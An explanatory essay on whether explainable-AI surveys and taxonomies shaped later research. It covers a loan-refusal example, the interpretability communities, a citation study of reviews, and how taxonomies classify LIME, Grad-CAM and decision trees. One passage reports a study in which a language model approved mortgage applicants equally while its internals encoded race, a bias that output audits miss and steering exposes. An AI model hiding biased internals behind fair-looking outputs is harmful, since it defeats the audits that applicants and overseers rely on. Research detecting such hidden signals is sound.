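# How survey taxonomies and highly cited reviews shaped research in explainable AI

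## Explainable AI, its reviews, and what steering a field would mean

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops and studies explanations of AI systems for people. Most of its work concerns machine learning models, which are programs that learn rules from data, often in a form too large or complex for anyone to follow. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the abbreviation to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. Papers under the name stayed rare for more than a decade afterwards. For *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for the field's full name and found two papers from 2017, 22 from 2018 and rapid growth after that.

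The field has produced a great many reviews. A review, or survey, is a paper whose main contribution is to collect, organize and evaluate earlier work. XAI reviews often organize it with a taxonomy, a scheme that sorts methods into named categories by stated criteria. Some reviews are very narrow. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), for example, covers only language models that assess borrowers. There are even surveys of surveys, including one by Schwalbe and Finzel that covers more than 50. It is harder than it looks to tell whether these reviews changed what researchers did next or only recorded what they were already doing, and answering that question first requires defining some terms.

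### A refused loan

A bank might use a model to predict who will fall behind on a home equity line of credit, a loan secured on the borrower's house, and refuse an applicant because of the prediction. Financial firms must give clear reasons for a refusal, as Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. For a public competition, the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 real, anonymised applications, each with 23 features (recorded facts about the applicant's credit). The task is to predict whether the customer fell 90 days behind at least once in two years. One invented applicant has accounts that have been on file for 50 months on average and an external risk estimate of 74, where a higher score means safer.

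A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) includes a very short one for these data. Applicants whose accounts average more than 59.5 months on file count as good risks if their risk estimate is above 70.5. Applicants with younger accounts need an estimate above 78.5. Everyone else counts as a bad risk. The applicant therefore fails, and she can see that ten more months on file or five more points on the risk estimate would have been enough. The bank's lawyers can read the whole lending rule in a minute, and an engineer can check that it uses no other information.

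Such a tree is an inherently interpretable model, which means people can follow its reasoning directly. This one got 70.7 percent of unseen applications right. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), a paper about IBM's explanation software, reports that the best models of any kind reach about 74 percent on this dataset, so the simple tree is only a few points less accurate. But a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, as Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

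Now suppose that the bank uses a large neural network, a model made of many layers of simple units. Its staff can still produce a post hoc explanation, meaning one made after the model is trained. A common form is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The tool LIME makes many slightly changed copies of the application, records the network's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the scores. SHAP, a rival tool, bases its scores on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Both methods are model-agnostic, meaning they work on any model, because they need only its inputs and outputs.

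The applicant would receive a ranked list, perhaps with the risk estimate at the top and her short credit file below it. She would learn what counted against her but not how much of it would have to change, which needs a separate method. The bank could copy the top entries into its refusal letter, at the risk of confusing her. Chen and colleagues describe a credit agency's messages that praise a customer for low credit usage but also warn him about having fewer than five open accounts, so he cannot tell whether to borrow more or less. An engineer probably gets the most from the scores, for example by noticing that the network relies on a field it should ignore. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes the outputs of current explanation tools in credit scoring as alien to people without machine learning experience.

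Scores of this kind can also be exact. Chen and colleagues built an additive model for the FICO data in which a risk estimate of 74 contributes 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 0.269 points towards a prediction of default. The model computes this sum as part of its prediction, whereas LIME approximates a model's calculation from the outside.

An engineer can also examine the inside of a network. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) does this with Gemma-3, an open language model from Google. Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or of White Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate, but inside the network the difference between the paired applications grew from layer to layer. Magnifying this difference and adding it back in at the middle layers reversed nearly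 all the decisions in one direction and far fewer in the other. Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the signal to specific components.

The bank learns that an audit of outputs can miss a weakness that a hostile prompt or a little retraining would expose, and the engineer learns which layers to watch, but none of this helps the applicant. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that language models are not standard tools for scoring credit and usually do worse than established models on tabular data. Their study is therefore better evidence about the method than about current lending.

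Work of this sort belongs to mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside a trained network. Researchers often look for a circuit, a group of connected components that carries out an identifiable task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives an example from language models in which some components find an earlier "A" in the text, others pick up the letter that followed it, and together they let the model continue "ABABA" with "B".

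The literature also repeatedly distinguishes local explanations from global ones, and interpretability from explainability. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate the local kind with a rejected loan application. LIME's scores are local, while the short tree is both local and global, because the applicant's path through it explains her case and the whole tree explains everyone's. Interpretability is the wider aim of understanding how a model works or why it gave an output. Arya and colleagues use the word more or less interchangeably with explainability. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, regard that as a misuse that keeps the field from finding common ground.

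### Three communities

Explainable AI researchers belong to at least three communities, and a review that one community reads may never reach the others.

The XAI community, meaning researchers who work under that name, studies explanations of all types of models for many audiences, including loan applicants, doctors and regulators. Its standard tools include LIME and SHAP.

The NLP interpretability community developed within natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Its members have analysed the insides of language models since about 2016, initially to find out what linguistic structure the models had learned. They started their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added a track on the subject to its main conference in 2020.

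The mechanistic interpretability community formed around a series of online articles that OpenAI researchers began publishing in March 2020. The first articles were about image models. Many of the community's members came from alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023, members shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops.

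Because the two language-model communities use heavily overlapping methods, Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by their lead authors' backgrounds. Those who entered through the mechanistic or alignment community count as mechanistic, and those with close ties to ACL count as NLP. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka sort by method instead, and place mechanistic interpretability inside XAI as a post hoc, model-specific approach. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, extend the label to older XAI work with similar aims, though they note that mechanistic researchers write more for other researchers and developers than for end users. The mortgage study is hard to classify by either background or method, because two central bank employees applied mechanistic techniques to a question from consumer lending and paid for part of the computing with a grant for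 AI safety research.

### Surveys, conceptual papers and opinion papers

Some of the texts that XAI researchers treat as landmarks are conceptual or opinion papers rather than surveys. Researchers write conceptual papers to propose what terms should mean or which distinctions matter, and opinion papers to argue for a course of action. A survey writer can influence readers by including or omitting a method, while an opinion writer has to persuade them. These categories overlap. Doshi-Velez and Kim call their paper a review, although most of it is a proposal for definitions and tests, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues propose a new definition of explainable AI within a survey of about 400 works.

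The main texts, by year of first release:

- 2016: Lipton, on the several things "interpretability" could mean (conceptual).
- 2017: Doshi-Velez and Kim, on defining interpretability and testing for it (conceptual).
- 2017: Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, on what the social sciences know about explanation (conceptual).
- 2018: Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (survey with a taxonomy).
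- 2018: Adadi and Berrada, on XAI in general (survey).
- 2018: Gilpin and colleagues, another standard reference for later reviewers (survey).
- 2018: Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a case for inherently interpretable models (opinion; journal version 2019).
- 2019: *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, IBM's taxonomy, released together with software (survey with a taxonomy).
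- 2019: Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, on XAI and responsible AI (survey with two taxonomies).
- 2020: Vilone and Longo, who also reviewed 53 earlier surveys (survey).
- 2021: Linardatos and colleagues, on XAI methods (survey).
- 2021: *Interpretable Machine Learning*, on inherently interpretable models and ten open challenges (survey).
- 2021: Schwalbe and Finzel, on the surveys themselves (survey of surveys with a taxonomy).
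- 2021: Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers*, on a central method of NLP interpretability (survey; journal version 2022).
- 2024: Bereska and Gavves, on mechanistic interpretability for AI safety (survey with a taxonomy).
- 2024: Saphra and Wiegreffe, on four meanings of "mechanistic" (conceptual).
- 2025: Williams and colleagues, on why the mechanistic community needs philosophers (opinion).
- 2025: *Towards Transparent AI*, on explainable language models, with a section on mechanistic work (survey).
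- 2025: Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, on mechanistic methods as a branch of XAI (survey with a taxonomy).
- 2026: *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, on mechanistic interpretability in language models (survey).

### Steering and recording

Several of these reviews were meant to influence later research. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hoped that their taxonomy would "stimulate future research advances". Schwalbe and Finzel meant theirs, among other things, to help researchers find little-explored combinations of properties, so that an empty cell in the scheme suggests a project. We can infer little from these aims about whether other researchers followed them.

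A review steers a field if some researchers choose different problems, words or tests because it exists. This is hard to prove because it depends on what they would have chosen without the review. The reviewers may instead have recorded a choice their colleagues had already made. LIME's inventors published it in 2016, so no survey from 2018 can explain why they built a local, model-agnostic method. The growth of the whole field is hard to attribute to surveys for the same reason. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues counted publications in Scopus and dated the surge of interest to 2017, before most of the surveys on the list existed. That same year, Doshi-Velez and Kim found more than 20,000 publications related to interpretability on Google Scholar from the previous five years.

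A survey that at first only records existing research can later steer it. Newcomers who learn the subject from the survey may take its headings for the natural divisions of the field and look for problems under them. So a review can't have started a practice that predates it, but it may have prolonged that practice.

Borrowed wording is the easiest sign of a review's influence to find. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as being able to explain something "or to present in understandable terms to a human". Guidotti and colleagues replaced "present" with "provide the meaning", and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues used the altered phrase in their survey. Reviewers evidently took vocabulary from earlier reviews. But repeating a definition takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to run a different experiment, so this is weak evidence that reviews steered the field in any important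 sense.

Testimony is better evidence, but it is rarer. Arya and colleagues at IBM describe a financial institution whose data scientists wanted four questions answered about each of their models, including which features drove a decision and what small change would reverse it. The IBM team learned that its toolkit had inspired some of the questions, so a catalogue of methods did change what people asked. However, these people were practitioners rather than researchers, the catalogue came with working code and IBM's help, and the account comes from the toolkit's makers.

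The most convincing evidence would come from comparing two methods with similar records, one that a survey covered and one that it left out, before and after the survey's publication. Co-citation allows a similar check. When a later paper cites two works, it suggests that readers see them as related. If pairs that a survey grouped together become co-cited more often and comparable pairs do not, the grouping probably had an effect. If researchers in separate communities, such as NLP or mechanistic interpretability, had made the same shift at the same time without reading the XAI surveys, a shared cause such as a new type of model would be the more likely explanation.

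Advice that researchers ignored is also evidence of how much a paper steered the field. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim urged researchers to test explanations on real people doing real tasks. If thousands of authors cited that advice but the share of papers with such experiments hardly changed, the paper had little effect on how researchers tested explanations.

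## How review articles change what later papers cite

In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) compared articles' citations before and after a review covered them, though not for XAI. They followed about 5.9 million articles from 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016.

They counted something as a review only if it appeared in one of the 54 Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite established experts to summarize a topic. This gave them 6,495 reviews. They chose this narrow definition because databases label reviews unreliably, and because any review it misses ends up in the comparison group, which makes the effect look smaller. For the corpus, they collected every article in the 50 journals that each Annual Reviews title cited most. About 509,000 of these articles were cited in at least one review, and 140,000 in more than one.

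### Fewer citations for most papers

Citations to a paper usually rise for some years and then fall, so simply comparing the years before and after a review would mislead. McMahan and McFarland used a negative-binomial model, a form of regression suited to counts that are mostly small but occasionally very large. The model gives each article its own curve of rising and falling attention, then estimates how far citations depart from that curve after a review. Without the controls for journal, subject, length and reference list, it looks like this:

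log(expected citations in a year) = age curve + b × log₂(1 + reviews so far) + c × reviewability

Citations from the reviews do not count towards the total. The reviewability term controls for the possibility that reviewers choose papers whose citations were about to change anyway. For each review, McMahan and McFarland looked for omitted papers that other authors often cited alongside the included ones. A paper with a high reviewability score could easily have appeared in more reviews than it did. Dropping this control changed the other estimates little.

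McMahan and McFarland estimated b, the coefficient on log₂(1 + reviews), at −0.119. A first review raises log₂(1 + reviews) from 0 to 1, which multiplies expected citations by e^−0.119, or 0.888, a loss of about 11 percent in every later year. They put the loss after a third review at about 30 percent, but three reviews count as 2 on their scale, which gives a loss of about 21 percent (0.888²). A 30 percent loss (0.888³) would take seven reviews.

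These figures describe a notional average article. Among articles that had appeared in a review, the median multiplier was 0.617, a loss of 38 percent. The two numbers differ because the median leaves out articles that never appeared in a review. The model allows every article its own review effect, but most articles were never in a review, so the data contain no information about their effects. McMahan and McFarland acknowledge that these articles can pull the estimated average towards zero. In a simpler version of the model, where the effect varied only between journals, the average coefficient was about −0.40, a loss of about a third, which is much closer to the median.

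For a paper that would otherwise receive 10 citations a year, the two estimates give:

| Reviews so far | Using the average coefficient | Using the median multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 3.8 |

The median column better shows what happened to reviewed papers, but results varied very widely. About 30 percent of reviewed papers gained citations. Only about 12 percent of those, or fewer than 4 percent of all reviewed papers, more than doubled their citations. Times Higher Education's *Literature reviews ‘poach attention’ from original research* (2021) gave the 38 percent as an average loss, which makes the effect sound more uniform than it was.

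### From clusters to hubs

McMahan and McFarland used these results to test three theories of how a review affects citations to the papers it covers. In the spotlight theory, a review brings attention to all of them, so their citations should rise. In the black-box theory, it turns a topic into settled knowledge that authors can cite as a unit, so the individual studies should all lose citations to a similar degree. In the exemplar theory, it selects a few papers to represent the topic, and those gain citations while the rest lose them.

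The overall loss of citations counts against the spotlight theory. It is compatible with both of the others, so McMahan and McFarland also examined how the papers within a topic related to one another. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They treated the papers on a review's reference list as the topic.
2. They linked any two of these papers that another article cited together, with a stronger link for more frequent co-citation. They drew one such network for the seven years before the review and one for the seven years after.
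3. They measured the average path length, meaning how far apart two papers are when one travels along the links. They also measured clustering, meaning how often two papers that share a neighbour also link to each other. They compared both figures with those of random networks in which each paper had the same total strength of links.
4. They did the same for the reference lists of articles that were not reviews, and compared the changes.

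Before a review, a typical topic consisted of several tight clusters with a few papers bridging them. Afterwards, the average path between papers shortened by 0.145 standard deviations and clustering fell by 0.208, relative to the reference lists of other articles. Papers were now close to each other because they connected to the same hub, but they had fewer direct links to one another.

One example is a 1997 review of climate models that include economics and policy. Research on regional policy, uncertainty and the physical climate had formed separate clusters, which merged after the review. Clancy, in *Literature reviews and innovation*, points to one paper that had few citations before the review but was linked to two of the clusters, and that became the hub afterward.

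In an analysis of 589,735 papers, McMahan and McFarland found that reviews especially favoured papers that were already central to a topic and also connected otherwise separate parts of it. The advantage was small. A paper in the top 5 percent on both measures had an expected rise in centrality of a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. They found no sign that reviews gave an extra advantage to papers that already had many citations.

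This pattern fits the exemplar theory best. Some black-boxing may happen too, but it can't explain why a minority of papers gain or why the gains depend on a paper's position. If XAI works the same way, a prominent survey covering both image classifiers and credit models should help a paper that researchers in both areas already cite, while the more specialised papers in each area should lose some of their links to each other.

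### Whether the reviews caused the change

Editors may commission a review just as a topic begins to consolidate on its own. McMahan and McFarland tried to allow for this by matching about 6,500 reviews with other articles whose reference lists had looked similar beforehand in size, age, popularity and structure. Most of the effect on path length remained, at 0.109 standard deviations. The effect on clustering shrank from 0.208 to 0.070, so about two-thirds of the apparent break-up of clusters wasn't specific to Annual Reviews.

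Many of the matched articles were reviews in other journals, so the comparison measures what an Annual Reviews article adds beyond the effect of an ordinary review or a similarly broad paper. The two-thirds that disappeared could be due to natural development or to ordinary reviews.

McMahan and McFarland also repeated the analysis after removing every article that cited the review, and the results barely changed. They took this to mean that reviews influence even authors who don't cite them. But we would see the same results if the topic had been consolidating anyway, so this check does little to show whether the review caused the consolidation.

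Clancy similarly objects that matching on numbers can miss differences that would be obvious to people in the field. He would prefer an experiment in which editors commissioned many reviews and published a random selection. The nearest substitute he found is a 2019 study by Thompson and Hanley, who had graduate students write 98 Wikipedia articles on chemistry and econometrics and published a random half. The papers cited in the published articles later received 91 percent more citations than those cited in the unpublished ones.

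So a summary can cause researchers to cite different work. Papers listed in Wikipedia gained citations, whereas papers typically lose them after an Annual Reviews article covers them. The difference is probably because few researchers will cite Wikipedia itself, so it takes few citations away from the papers it lists.

In an earlier study, *The kiss of death?*, Lachance, Poirier and Larivière (2014) looked at biomedical papers from 1990 that were first cited in a review in 1992 or 1995. They found no significant change afterwards in the share of its lifetime citations that a paper received each year. They studied review articles in general rather than one prestigious series, which may explain the different results.

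Later work on the disruption index gives that explanation some support. A paper scores highly on this index when later papers cite it without also citing its references, which is roughly what happens when a review replaces the work it covers. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reports that reviews consistently score higher than the articles they cite. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) introduces a different index and reports mixed results. By that measure, articles in the prestigious Reviews of Modern Physics tended to displace earlier work, but articles that the Web of Science database classifies as reviews mostly did not. Both groups scored as disruptive on the older index, so the result depends on the measure as well as the type of review.

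### Large fields keep citing the same works

Citations can also concentrate on a few works without reviews. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014 across 241 subjects. Artificial intelligence was one of the ten largest specialised subjects.

The study compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same. The expected correlation was 0.25 in a year with 1,000 new papers and 0.74 in a year with 100,000. In very large fields, the top papers on average received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer.

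When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent, and the share going to the least-cited half had fallen from 43.7 percent to slightly above 20 percent. New papers could still become some of the most cited in a large field, but rarely by gradually gaining readers. Chu and Evans estimated that a paper that eventually entered the top 0.1 percent took a median of nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field with 100,000.

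Chu and Evans's explanation is that readers overloaded with new papers judge them by their relation to familiar ones, so authors cite the familiar ones to show where their own work belongs. Even veteran researchers cited the best-known papers more often when their field was publishing more, though Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. They also found that new papers in large fields displace earlier work less often, but this finding relies on the disruption index, which *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) criticizes as prone to measurement error. Their results on rankings and citation shares don't depend on the index.

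This makes citation patterns in XAI harder to interpret, because the field grew quickly in the same years that its best-known surveys appeared. If citations after 2018 concentrated on LIME, SHAP and a handful of surveys, the cause could be the surveys, the field's growth, or both reinforcing each other. An early survey might become familiar, then keep its position because newcomers had too much else to read. However, Chu and Evans studied whole subjects and could not test whether the same thing happens in areas as small as XAI.

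### How far this applies to XAI

McMahan and McFarland's percentages should not be applied directly to XAI, because their corpus consists of journal articles, and LIME and SHAP were both published at conferences. The loss might be smaller in XAI. Articles whose references were mostly to journal papers in the database lost more after a review, and no other article or journal trait in the model made as much difference. XAI papers cite many conference papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). But this is a guess, because the articles in the corpus with few database references may have cited books rather than conference papers or preprints.

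XAI also has too little history for the same analysis. McMahan and McFarland required ten years of citations for each article, which LIME reached only in 2026. Their co-citation networks covered seven years on either side of a review, and the seven years before the 2018 surveys contain very little XAI research. Computer science papers tend to lose their share of citations quickly in any case. *Relay-Linking Models for Prominence and Obsolescence in Evolving Networks* (2016) reports that papers from 1971 to 1980 received 70.5 percent of computer science citations in that decade, 29.2 percent in the next and 6.4 percent in the one after. If an explanation method loses citations after a survey, its age may be the reason.

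XAI surveys differ from Annual Reviews articles mainly in who writes them. Annual Reviews editors choose their authors, but anyone can write an XAI survey and post it online, and many of these surveys cover the same ground. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, studied nearly 17 million journal articles and found that computer science was among the three fields where the share of reviews grew fastest, at roughly 4 to 5 percent a year. Systematic reviews, which follow an explicit search procedure, have lost part of their citation advantage as their numbers have grown, while less formal narrative reviews have kept theirs.

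Most of the evidence from computer science concerns how many citations surveys receive, rather than how they affect other papers. *Citations in Software Engineering* (2019) notes that reviews receive more citations than original studies in two areas of software testing. But *Tell Me How to Survey* (2021) describes a collection of 9,321 computer science surveys, of which 17.8 percent had no citations and 5.3 percent had more than 500. If surveys steered XAI, then, probably only a few prominent ones did, and the dozens of others are useful mainly as evidence of what their authors had read.

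Uninvited surveys have since become so common that arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, has restricted them. Under the policy announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), a journal or conference must peer review and accept a computer science review before it can be submitted to arXiv. The server was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, and its staff blamed language models for making them easy to produce, according to the news site 404 Media. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) warns that such surveys may collect citations just because they are easy to find. This is a reason to discount the citation counts of recent XAI surveys, but it can't explain the success of those from 2018 and 2019, which predate AI-generated surveys.

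Even proof that reviews change what later papers cite would not show that they change which experiments researchers run. A survey can also shape papers that never cite it, and plagiarism in computer science provides some crude examples. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) identifies thirteen papers with some form of plagiarism. Three reused figures from the field's most-cited survey without credit and two more copied most of its text, so their readers were learning the older survey's view of the field.

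## The categories that most reviews came to share

Readers can adopt a survey's categories without citing it. XAI reviews share four main distinctions: whether people can follow a model directly or need a post hoc explanation, whether an explanation is local or global, whether a method is model-agnostic or model-specific, and what form the explanation takes. Some of these distinctions are older than the surveys. Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks had already separated "pedagogical" methods, which only query a model, from "decompositional" methods, which use its internal structure.

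### Four early schemes

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Transparency could mean three things:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
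- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as a test in a decision tree for patients with high blood pressure.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. For deep networks, nobody could.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, people understand how a linear model with thousands of inputs learns, but they can't work through its calculations by hand.

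Lipton described four common forms of post hoc explanation: text, visualizations of what a model has learned, local explanations, and examples that the model treats as similar. He called the overall division useful but "not absolute", and offered the paper as a first step towards a full taxonomy. He demanded that authors say which kind of interpretability they claim and then show that they have achieved it.

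Guidotti and colleagues wanted to help researchers look up methods. Someone who knows the problem, the type of black box (a model whose reasoning people can't follow) and the kind of explanation needed should be able to find suitable work. They distinguished four problems:

- Model explanation: build an understandable model that imitates the whole black box.
- Outcome explanation: give the reasons for one prediction.
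- Inspection: produce a picture or text that shows how the black box behaves, such as a plot of its predictions against one feature.
- Transparent design: train an understandable model directly on the data.

In their notation, b is the black box and D a set of data. Model explanation and outcome explanation both require a procedure f such that

f(b, D) = c

where c is a second predictor that imitates b. For model explanation, people must be able to understand c as a whole, while for outcome explanation they only need its reasons for a single case. Transparent design starts from D alone and has no b to imitate.

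An imitation therefore gets two scores. Accuracy measures how often its predictions match the true outcomes, and fidelity measures how often they match the black box's predictions. Suppose a bank's network predicts 80 of 100 loans correctly, and a simple tree agrees with the network on 95 of the 100. The tree's fidelity is 95 percent, but its accuracy could be from 75 to 85 percent, depending on how many of the five loans they disagree on the network predicted correctly.

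Guidotti and colleagues also sorted methods by data type, type of black box and "explanator", their word for the form an explanation takes. They listed eight explanators, including decision trees, rules, feature importance and salient masks, which highlight the decisive parts of an image or text. Their main table contains 54 methods: 22 for model explanation, 13 for inspection, 12 for transparent design and 7 for explaining single outcomes.

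By late 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues described local explanations and feature scores as increasingly the most adopted ways to explain deep networks. The 2018 survey is unlikely to have caused this by featuring local methods prominently, since they were its smallest group. The spread of deep networks is probably a better explanation, because five of the seven local methods were made for them.

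Adadi and Berrada wrote *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* to give researchers and practitioners an entry point and a holistic view of the field. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, they discussed 381 papers, including work on metrics, human cognition and human-machine systems. This breadth left little room for detail. Schwalbe and Finzel rated how thoroughly surveys discuss each method from 1 to 5, and gave a 1 to both this survey and the one by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Readers of either survey would have learned more about how methods are classified than about how they work.

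Barredo Arrieta and colleagues meant their taxonomy as reference material for newcomers. It first separates transparent models from post hoc techniques. The transparent models fall into six families: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour models, rule-based models, additive models and Bayesian models. The post hoc techniques are divided into model-agnostic ones and those made for a particular type of model, and both groups are then sorted by six kinds of explanation: text, visual, local, by example, by simplification (building a simpler model that imitates the original) and by feature relevance.

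The 2020 review "Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI" includes a second taxonomy for deep learning alone. It distinguishes explanations of how a network processes an input, explanations of what information the network contains, and networks designed to be easier to interpret.

| Dividing line | Lipton | Guidotti and colleagues | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues |
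|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent or post hoc | Transparency or post hoc interpretability | Transparent design or explaining a black box | Transparent models or post hoc techniques |
| Local or global | Local explanation is one of four post hoc forms | Outcome explanation or model explanation | Local explanation is one of six post hoc kinds |
| Model-agnostic or model-specific | No separate category | Type of black box, with "agnostic" as one type | First division of post hoc techniques |
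| Form of explanation | Text, visualization, example | Eight explanators | Text, visual, example, simplification, feature relevance |

None of these schemes classifies explanations by who receives them. Guidotti and colleagues listed the user's expertise and available time as dimensions of interpretability, but only a few of the works they reviewed considered expertise, and none measured how long people needed to understand an explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues called the audience the cornerstone of the field and included it in their definition of explainable AI, but they built their taxonomy around models and techniques.

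### LIME, Grad-CAM and a decision tree

Three familiar methods show how far the schemes agree. LIME, described earlier, fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one case. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, the standard type for images when these surveys appeared. It measures how strongly the network's score for a class, such as "dog", depends on the last convolutional layer, and turns the result into a coarse map of the image regions that mattered to that score.

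| Method | Lipton | Guidotti and colleagues | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Local explanation | Outcome explanation by feature importance, for any model | Model-agnostic; both simplification and local explanation |
| Grad-CAM | Local explanation, if we treat it as a saliency map | Outcome explanation by salient mask, for deep networks | Specific to convolutional networks; feature relevance and visual explanation |
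| Decision tree | Not interpretable by nature; size matters | Transparent design, or an explanation of another model | Transparent model at any size, or a simplification of another model |

The reviews disagree about LIME mostly because they name different parts of the method. Guidotti and colleagues named its output, a list of weighted features, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues named the simple model that produces the weights. Both descriptions are correct, but the choice affects which methods a reader will compare. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put SHAP under feature relevance, separating it from LIME even though the two rival tools would give the loan applicant the same kind of ranked list. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a systematic review of other reviews, puts both tools under feature importance.

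Grad-CAM is easier to classify. Lipton did not discuss it, but he put saliency maps, which also highlight influential parts of an image, under local explanations. He used "visualization" only for pictures of what a model has learned in general, although a reader might reasonably expect a coloured map of an image to belong in that category.

The decision tree is a more serious case because the schemes disagree about whether it is interpretable at all. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classified trees as transparent and as needing no post hoc analysis. In their scheme, a tree loses simulatability and then decomposability as it grows, but it still counts as transparent. Lipton denied that any type of model is interpretable by nature. He also noted that each case follows only one path, so a person might trace a single prediction through a tree too large to grasp as a whole.

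Guidotti and colleagues counted decision trees among the few models that researchers recognize as interpretable. They also listed trees as explanations of other models, and 12 of the 22 model explanation methods they listed produce a tree. Trepan, from 1996, queries a neural network and grows a tree from its outputs. If a bank used such a tree to explain its network, the tree would be a post hoc explanation, even if it contained the same tests as a tree the bank had trained directly on loan records.

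Trepan is also hard to classify as model-agnostic or model-specific. Its inventors presented it as a way to explain neural networks. Guidotti and colleagues listed it that way too, but acknowledged that it could explain any model because it only uses the model's outputs.

### What the surveys of surveys found

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. He picked papers he considered representative and did not claim to have searched systematically. The only distinctions he found throughout the group were inherent or post hoc, model-agnostic or model-specific, and local or global. Beyond that, he identified four ways to build a taxonomy:

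- Five papers took a conceptual approach. They treated each dividing line as a separate dimension, so that every method has a value on each.
- Four, including Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, took a mixed approach, with the common distinctions at the top of a tree and kinds of explanation at the bottom.
- One sorted methods by how they work, for example by changing the inputs slightly or by using the model's internal structure.
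- One sorted them by result: feature importance, examples, or a surrogate model, meaning a simple model that stands in for the original.

Reviews commonly consider the form of an explanation, but they don't share a set of categories for it. Vilone and Longo used form as their main criterion in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, which sorts explanations into numbers, rules, text, visuals and mixtures of these. They thought researchers had neglected output format even though it affects who can use an explanation, and that numbers suit experts better than laypeople.

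They started with about 170 peer-reviewed papers from Google Scholar and followed reference lists until they found nothing new. They left out studies that only applied existing methods to a practical problem, which kept the task manageable but also removed many papers that might have shown which formats people used in practice.

Schwalbe and Finzel searched more widely than Speith. They looked for work from 2010 to 2021, scanned the titles of the first 300 Google Scholar results for each search, read promising abstracts and then followed references. They reviewed over 70 surveys and described more than 50 in detail, choosing those that were highly cited or of general interest. They found many overlaps, but the most detailed collections each included properties that the others lacked. They thought familiar questions, such as whether a method is local or needs access to the model, captured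 only a small part of how methods differ. Favoring highly cited surveys probably makes the field look more uniform than it was, since unusual taxonomies that few people cited were less likely to be included.

The *Tertiary Review* has the most explicit selection rules. A team from two Dutch universities searched five databases, found 229 articles and added one by hand. Removing duplicates left 197. They kept only peer-reviewed systematic reviews or meta-analyses of XAI methods, in English and available in full. Screening titles and abstracts reduced the set to 51, and a quality check left 40. They found another 27 in the reference lists but did not have time to read them in full.

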